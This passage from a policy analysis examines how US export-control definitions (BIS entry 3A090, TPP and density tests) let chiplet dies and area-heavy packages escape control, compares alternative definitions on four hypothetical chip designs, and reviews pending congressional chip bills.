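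The change also affects ordinary products. The XRING O1, a phone processor announced in 2025 by the Chinese company Xiaomi, has 19 billion transistors by Xiaomi's count and a TPP of only a few hundred. Until November, a foundry that packaged such a chip itself could have overcome the presumption with its own attestation. According to 이, the foundry can no longer do so and would have to ask BIS for a licence to ship the chip to China.

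According to the same article, the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip below the transistor limit. The two-die package above shows why the limit alone could not prevent this. The new test depends on finding out who really owns the designer, which can be harder than counting transistors. It may also reduce business for Korean companies, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean and small designers without approved status had been the main users of the routes that BIS has narrowed.

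The transistor count still matters for designers in other countries. It may matter more from January 2027, when a small German or Japanese designer that has not applied for approval will no longer be authorised and its foundry will have to use the count instead. The position of Israeli designers is less certain. Israel is in group D:4, which would exclude them on 이's description, but BIS exempts Israel from the usual licence requirement for that group, so the BIS summary suggests that they keep all three routes. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

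## Comparing definitions that would close the gap

The presumption for foundries and packagers restricts many loose dies without changing how anyone calculates total processing performance (TPP) or performance density. It doesn't bind other exporters, and a trusted designer can overcome it by giving the figures for a single die. Closing the gap for all exporters would require changing the test in 3A090 itself.

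### Four test designs

The comparison uses four imaginary products, all designed for data centres.

| | Large die | Eight-die package | Each loose die | Area-heavy package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 16,000 | 12,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Compute dies (mm²) | 800 | 600 | 75 | 400 |
| Other FinFET dies (mm²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,200 |
| Performance density | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.54 |
| Estimated transistors (billion) | 112 | 84 | 10.5 | 133 |
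| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 4,800 | None attached | 1,600 |
| Links to other chips, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1,200 | 400 |

The large die is close to an H200. The eight-die package has somewhat less performance, spread over small dies with a TPP of 1,500 each. The loose dies are the same eight before a packager joins them, and their 1,200 GB/s links are meant to connect neighbouring dies. The area-heavy package has one compute die with a performance density of 10, but its large input/output dies, made on an old 12-nanometre process, lower the package's density to 1.54.

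| Definition | Large die | Eight-die package | Loose dies | Area-heavy package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present package sum | Controlled | Controlled | Free | Free |
| Present sum, plus a TPP limit of 800 for loose dies | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Free |
| Present sum, counting only compute-die area | Controlled | Controlled | Free | Controlled |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, whatever the area | Controlled | Controlled | Free | Controlled |
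| 2022 test: 4,800 or more, and links of 600 GB/s or more | Controlled | Controlled | Free | Free |
| 30 billion transistors or more in the final package | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | Controlled | Controlled | Free | Controlled |
| Present sum, plus a clause on dies designed to be combined | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Free |

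The limit of 800 is just an example. Only the transistor count covers all four designs by itself, but it also covers many products that have little to do with AI.

The current sum is a reasonable baseline. Designers can calculate it, it doesn't restrict most ordinary chips, and it treats the eight-die package as the single accelerator that a customer would buy. Its two failures in the table have different causes. The loose dies are uncontrolled because BIS assesses them before anyone combines them, while the area-heavy package is uncontrolled because silicon that does no computing adds to its area. A change that fixes one failure usually doesn't fix the other.

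### A lower threshold for loose dies

A TPP limit of 800 for unpackaged dies would cover the loose dies immediately. The designer can calculate a die's TPP without knowing what package it will go into, but foundries and packagers may not be able to. In comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) pointed out that they are not allowed to rely on specifications from designers outside BIS's approved list, which leaves them with no information for calculating TPP.

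A designer could respond by shrinking each die to a TPP of 799. Matching the eight-die package would then take 16 dies, which would be harder to assemble but still possible. Lowering the limit again would cover more ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4060, a modest gaming card, already has a TPP of about 970. An exemption for chips outside data centres would protect it, but some designers sell the same die for both workstations and servers.

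Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as chips improve. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years. At that rate, a phone processor with a TPP of 320 would pass 800 in about 16 months. Phone chips probably won't improve that fast, but a low limit would still need frequent revision.

The drafter would also have to define "unpackaged". Otherwise a supplier could put each die in its own thin package and claim that the lower limit no longer applied, even if the customer then mounted several of these packages on one carrier. A better definition would cover any die that is not yet in the package the customer will use it in.

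The association also objected that the same silicon would be counted repeatedly. Wafers and dies often pass through several countries before they become chips, and under the AI Diffusion Rule each shipment would have used up part of a country's quota. In its hypothetical example, chips totalling 900,000 TPP used up 2.7 million TPP of quota. BIS never enforced those quotas, and an ordinary licence requirement involves no such total. A drafter can avoid the problem by using a loose die's TPP only to decide whether it needs a licence, and by counting only finished packages towards any quota.

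In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a related gap for unfinished wafers by rewriting a note on wafers to refer to all the entries in group 3A, including 3A090, and not just to 3A001. If a wafer's function has been determined, the exporter evaluates it against those entries even when it is unfinished. This undermines the argument, described earlier, that a wafer without wiring has a TPP of zero. The change doesn't help with the loose dies, because each of them has a TPP below 1,600 even when finished.

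### Changing how area counts

If only compute dies counted toward die area, the area-heavy package would have a density of 4,000 ÷ 400, or 10, and would fall under 3A090.a. The change would affect few ordinary products. Server processors often have large input/output dies, but most have a TPP well below 1,600, so density doesn't matter for them. Exporters could use the same die measurements as now.

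The difficulty is deciding what counts as a compute die. A designer could put a few multiply-accumulate units on each input/output die and call them all compute dies. If these units added 1% to the TPP of the area-heavy package, the package's density would be 4,040 ÷ 2,600, or 1.55, and it would again fall outside the controls. A drafter could count a die's area only if the die supplies a minimum share of the package's TPP, say 10%. A more exact rule would count only the area of the processing units, but then the exporter would need the chip's layout, and people would argue about where a processing unit ends.

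Counting only compute dies would also leave Nvidia's H20 outside 3A090, because all of its counted area is on one compute die, much of which is switched off or slowed down. To cover the H20, the definition would have to exclude disabled silicon from that area as well.

A rule with no area test would be much simpler. A limit of 1,600 for data-centre chips would cover both the area-heavy package and the H20, and an exporter could apply it with nothing but a datasheet. Questions about cache dies, base dies and the strip where the saw cuts would no longer matter. (Keeping only the 4,800 limit would be a mistake, because it would free every dense chip between 1,600 and 4,800.)

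Dropping area from the rule would mainly burden sellers of older equipment. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, so it needs no licence today but would need one after the change. BIS added density partly to separate such chips from newer ones that are more useful for AI, but that reason gets weaker as the old chips go out of use. Dropping area would also fix only half of the problem, because a designer could still respond with packages that have a TPP just under 1,600, or with loose dies.

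### Bandwidth between dies and between chips

The 2022 entry covered only chips with links of at least 600 GB/s and a processing score of at least 4,800. Toward the link threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted data transfers to or from other integrated circuits, except volatile memories such as DRAM.

This wording gives different results for the same links before and after packaging. A loose die is an integrated circuit, and its neighbours will be too, so its 1,200 GB/s of links would count. They would count even before the die has neighbours, because the test covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated rate. Once a packager joins the eight dies, the package is the integrated circuit that the exporter ships. The links between the dies are then internal wiring, and only the package's 900 GB/s to the outside would count.

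A designer could have exploited this by limiting the eight-die package's outside links to 599 GB/s. The package would then have been free of the 2022 controls at a TPP of 12,000, however fast its dies exchanged data with each other. Single-die chips could avoid the controls in the same way. Nvidia's A100 had 600 GB/s of links to other accelerators, and the company cut this to 400 GB/s in the A800, its version for China.

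The loose dies would not have been controlled under the 2022 rule either, because they met only its bandwidth condition. The gap for loose dies therefore already existed when that condition was dropped in 2023, and dropping it closed a larger gap for complete chips. But it also removed 3A090's only measure of whether a chip is built to work closely with others. A die with fast links for connecting to seven others now has the same classification as a stand-alone die with the same TPP and area.

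The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the change confusingly. When a commenter asked exactly how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS replied under Topic 21 that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the revised text of 3A090.a and .b contains no transfer rate.

A bandwidth test could be useful again if it applied to loose dies and had a lower performance limit. For example, a data-centre die could be controlled if it had a TPP of at least 800 and links of at least 600 GB/s. That would cover the loose dies in the comparison but not a typical gaming die, whose connection to its computer carries around 130 GB/s, counting both directions. Without a minimum TPP, the test would also cover network switches, which carry thousands of gigabytes a second but do almost no AI arithmetic.

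Designers usually know how fast their links are, and some exporters have needed a similar figure since 2022. Entry 3A991.p, which has much lighter controls, included a transfer-rate test of 150 GB/s. BIS appears to have kept that test in 2023.

There are at least two ways around such a test. One uses the exception for volatile memory. A cache die is volatile memory, so a chipmaker could have two compute dies exchange data through a shared cache die and report very little bandwidth. The drafter should limit the exception to memory that only one compute die uses.

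A designer could also avoid the limit of 800 GB/s by dividing the dies further. Splitting each loose die in half would give each half a TPP of 750 and perhaps 600 GB/s of links. A limit on the ratio of link bandwidth to TPP would be harder to avoid, because each half has the same ratio as the original die: 1,200 ÷ 1,500, or 0.8 GB/s per unit of TPP. BIS used similar reasoning when it chose bandwidth per square millimetre for HBM. A ratio would still need a minimum TPP of perhaps 100, or it would cover the small processor dies in ordinary servers, which have fast links and little AI performance.

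### Transistors and memory bandwidth

If the 30-billion-transistor limit applied to every exporter, it would cover the loose dies, because it counts the transistors in the planned package, and the area-heavy package, because extra FinFET silicon adds transistors. It would also cover network switches and some large laptop processors. A foundry would still have to rely on the customer's plan for the package, and a designer could avoid the limit by making smaller packages, since two of the loose dies together stay under it. A transistor count therefore works better as a reason to ask for more evidence, which is how BIS uses it, than as the definition of a controlled chip.

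A limit on memory bandwidth would be a useful addition for finished accelerators. The reported April 2025 limit of 1,400 GB/s would cover the area-heavy package and the H20, and exporters can find an accelerator's bandwidth on its datasheet. But a loose die has no memory attached. Even if BIS counted the bandwidth the die could use once packaged, each of the eight dies would have a share of only 600 GB/s, which is below the limit.

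Some gaming cards have memory bandwidth above 1,400 GB/s, including Nvidia's RTX 5090 at about 1,800, so this test would also need an exemption for chips outside data centres. The designer of the area-heavy package could avoid the limit by slowing its memory from 1,600 to 1,399 GB/s. The chip would then produce text more slowly, so the limit would still have some effect.

### Parts designed to be combined

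The EAR already contain a model for controlling parts that fall below a performance limit individually but exceed it together. Paragraph 4A003.c covers electronic assemblies specially designed or modified to raise performance by combining processors, if the combination's Adjusted Peak Performance would exceed the limit for a complete computer. It applies to assemblies that are individually below the limit when shipped separately. A note excludes assemblies made for a product family whose largest version stays within the limit.

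A similar clause for 3A090 could cover a data-centre die that its designer intends to combine with others in one package, if the largest planned package would meet a limit in 3A090.a or .b. The loose dies would be covered because the planned package has a TPP of 12,000. If the designer used the same die only in single-die products, the largest product would have a TPP of 1,500 and the die would stay uncontrolled. Adding a two-die product with a TPP of 3,000 would bring every die of that type under control, including those meant for the single-die version.

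This definition fits the problem most closely. It would exclude phone processors and most server processors without needing a special exemption, because even their largest packages have a low TPP. The burden would fall mainly on companies that sell one die for many purposes, and on distributors who don't know the designer's plans.

The designer can easily calculate the TPP of the largest package, but deciding what counts as a planned package is harder. Some chiplets use standard connections that let other companies combine them in ways the designer never considered. A designer could also say little about its plans and leave the package design to its customer.

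Copying the words "specially designed" from 4A003.c would create another loophole. Under the EAR's definition, a part is generally not "specially designed" if an equivalent part is already used in a product that is in production and is either uncontrolled or subject only to anti-terrorism controls. A designer could first sell a single-die accelerator with a TPP of 1,500, which would fall under 3A991.p, and then argue that the same die is not "specially designed" when used in larger packages.

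A rule could avoid these disputes by presuming that any data-centre die with links of 600 GB/s or more is meant to be combined with others, unless the designer shows that its largest package is below the limits. Foundries already work under a similar presumption, but this one would also apply to other exporters.

Such a clause would not cover the area-heavy package by itself, but combined with a plain TPP limit of 1,600, it would cover all four test designs with fewer side effects than the transistor count. The exporter would need to know the TPP of the package and, for loose dies, the speed of the links and the size of the largest planned package. Eight separate packages with a TPP of 1,500 each would still be uncontrolled, because neither change adds up the performance of all the packages on a board.

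### Positions of industry, researchers and BIS

Chipmakers mostly want export controls to cover fewer products, so they have had little reason to propose ways of covering loose dies. In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for rules that are simple to follow and enforce, are based on accurate data and take account of what foreign suppliers can offer. It warned that broad controls push customers towards non-American chips. These principles favour a test that a company can calculate from its own product over one that depends on a customer's plans.

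Nvidia and AMD have also lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip measures in the annual defence bill, according to a September report, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia's position may have changed since. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, now claimed to support it.

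FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports stricter controls, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, argues that Chinese substitutes such as Huawei's Ascend have lower memory bandwidth and weaker links between chips, which lengthens training and limits the size of models. If so, a rule that measures only arithmetic performance leaves out part of what Chinese buyers need from US chips.

The academic proposals address different problems. Ning and Wentzlaff's limits on architectural features would track a chip's real speed more closely than TPP does, but they would need a separate rule for dies. CSET's reading would add up the performance of separate packages on a board but not of eight loose dies in a box, because the loose dies share no substrate.

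The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to keep its wording specific. When commenters complained in 2023 that a general phrase covering other items with the same performance was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, BIS agreed and listed nine entries instead. It would probably want a clause on combined dies to be just as specific. But BIS does consider a designer's purpose when it has to. For example, the exemption for gaming chips depends on what the maker "designed or marketed" them for.

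### Definitions before Congress

Congress may soon write chip definitions into law. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three of the bills but had not released the final text by December 4.

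The most important bill here is the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which would set two levels of control for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Under the version introduced in the U.S. Senate in April 2026, BIS would have to send Congress details of each proposed licence for a "covered" chip at least 30 days before approving it, but would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip.

Covered chips include everything in 3A090, so the bill also applies to HBM sold separately. They also include any circuit with a processing unit that meets one of the bill's own limits. The TPP and density limits are the same as in 3A090, and the bandwidth limits match those reported from April 2025, including 1,100 GB/s for interconnect. A covered chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. A chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 is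 restricted if it reaches the ordinary limits on TPP and density.

| Test design | Result under the April text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large die | Covered, or restricted if new | TPP of 16,000 |
| Eight-die package | Covered, or restricted if new | TPP of 12,000 for the package |
| Loose dies | Possibly covered | Links of 1,200 GB/s |
| Area-heavy package | Covered | Memory bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s |

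The bill takes its definitions of TPP and density from 3A090 as of January 1, 2026, so it adds up the dies in a package the same way BIS does. It might be stricter than BIS on loose dies, perhaps by accident, because it does not define interconnect bandwidth. If the term includes links between dies, each loose die exceeds the 1,100 GB/s limit. BIS's January 2026 definition excludes links between circuits in the same package, but the bill does not adopt that definition, and a loose die is not in a package yet. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to specify whether interconnect bandwidth includes links between dies.

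The bandwidth limits also have no minimum TPP. A data-centre network switch with a small built-in processor could therefore be a covered chip. The bill excludes central processors and similar microprocessors, but it doesn't mention switches.

Under the density limit for restricted chips, a die can be restricted even if the chip that contains it is not. AMD's MI300X has a TPP of 20,918 and a density of 8.7. It was on the market before 2026, so it would be covered but not restricted. One of its compute dies has a TPP of about 2,615 and a density of about 22.7. That die would be restricted if shipped alone, and BIS could never license it for China. The date rule can also affect old dies, because a packager that combines them in a new product in 2027 would be marketing that product for the first time.

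The bill sets its own definitions of TPP and density, so BIS could not close the gap for those limits by rewriting the technical notes. But the bill also covers anything "classified under" 3A090, without tying this to the entry as it stood on a particular date. If BIS added a paragraph on loose dies to the entry, those dies would automatically become covered chips under the bill.

Two other phrases in the bill could cause trouble. The bill covers products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090, which resembles the general wording that BIS abandoned in 2023. Its exemption for chips outside data centres has no upper limit, whereas the one in 3A090 ends at a TPP of 4,800. A very powerful gaming chip could still be covered if the way its maker sold it did not fit the exemption's wording about data centres.

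The House texts are similar. Representative Brian Mast's proposal for the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), uses the same chip definitions as the Senate bill and lets Congress block a licence by joint resolution. The earlier House bill exempted chips outside data centres but did not exempt central processors.

The final version may differ. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that by July negotiators had shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. Faisal also describes new language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres. A company with a multi-die product should first check how the final text defines interconnect bandwidth and whether it keeps the density limit of 21.

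The other two bills add little on this point. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. A House proposal (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) uses the act's term "covered integrated circuit product", which the act, as introduced that year, tied to BIS's entries, so a die outside those entries would not need tracking. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, so it would affect whether Chinese companies can make their own dies but not how imported dies are classified. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* sets out the case for passing all three bills together, because one restricts the chips, one detects smuggling, and one stops China from getting advanced equipment through foreign suppliers.
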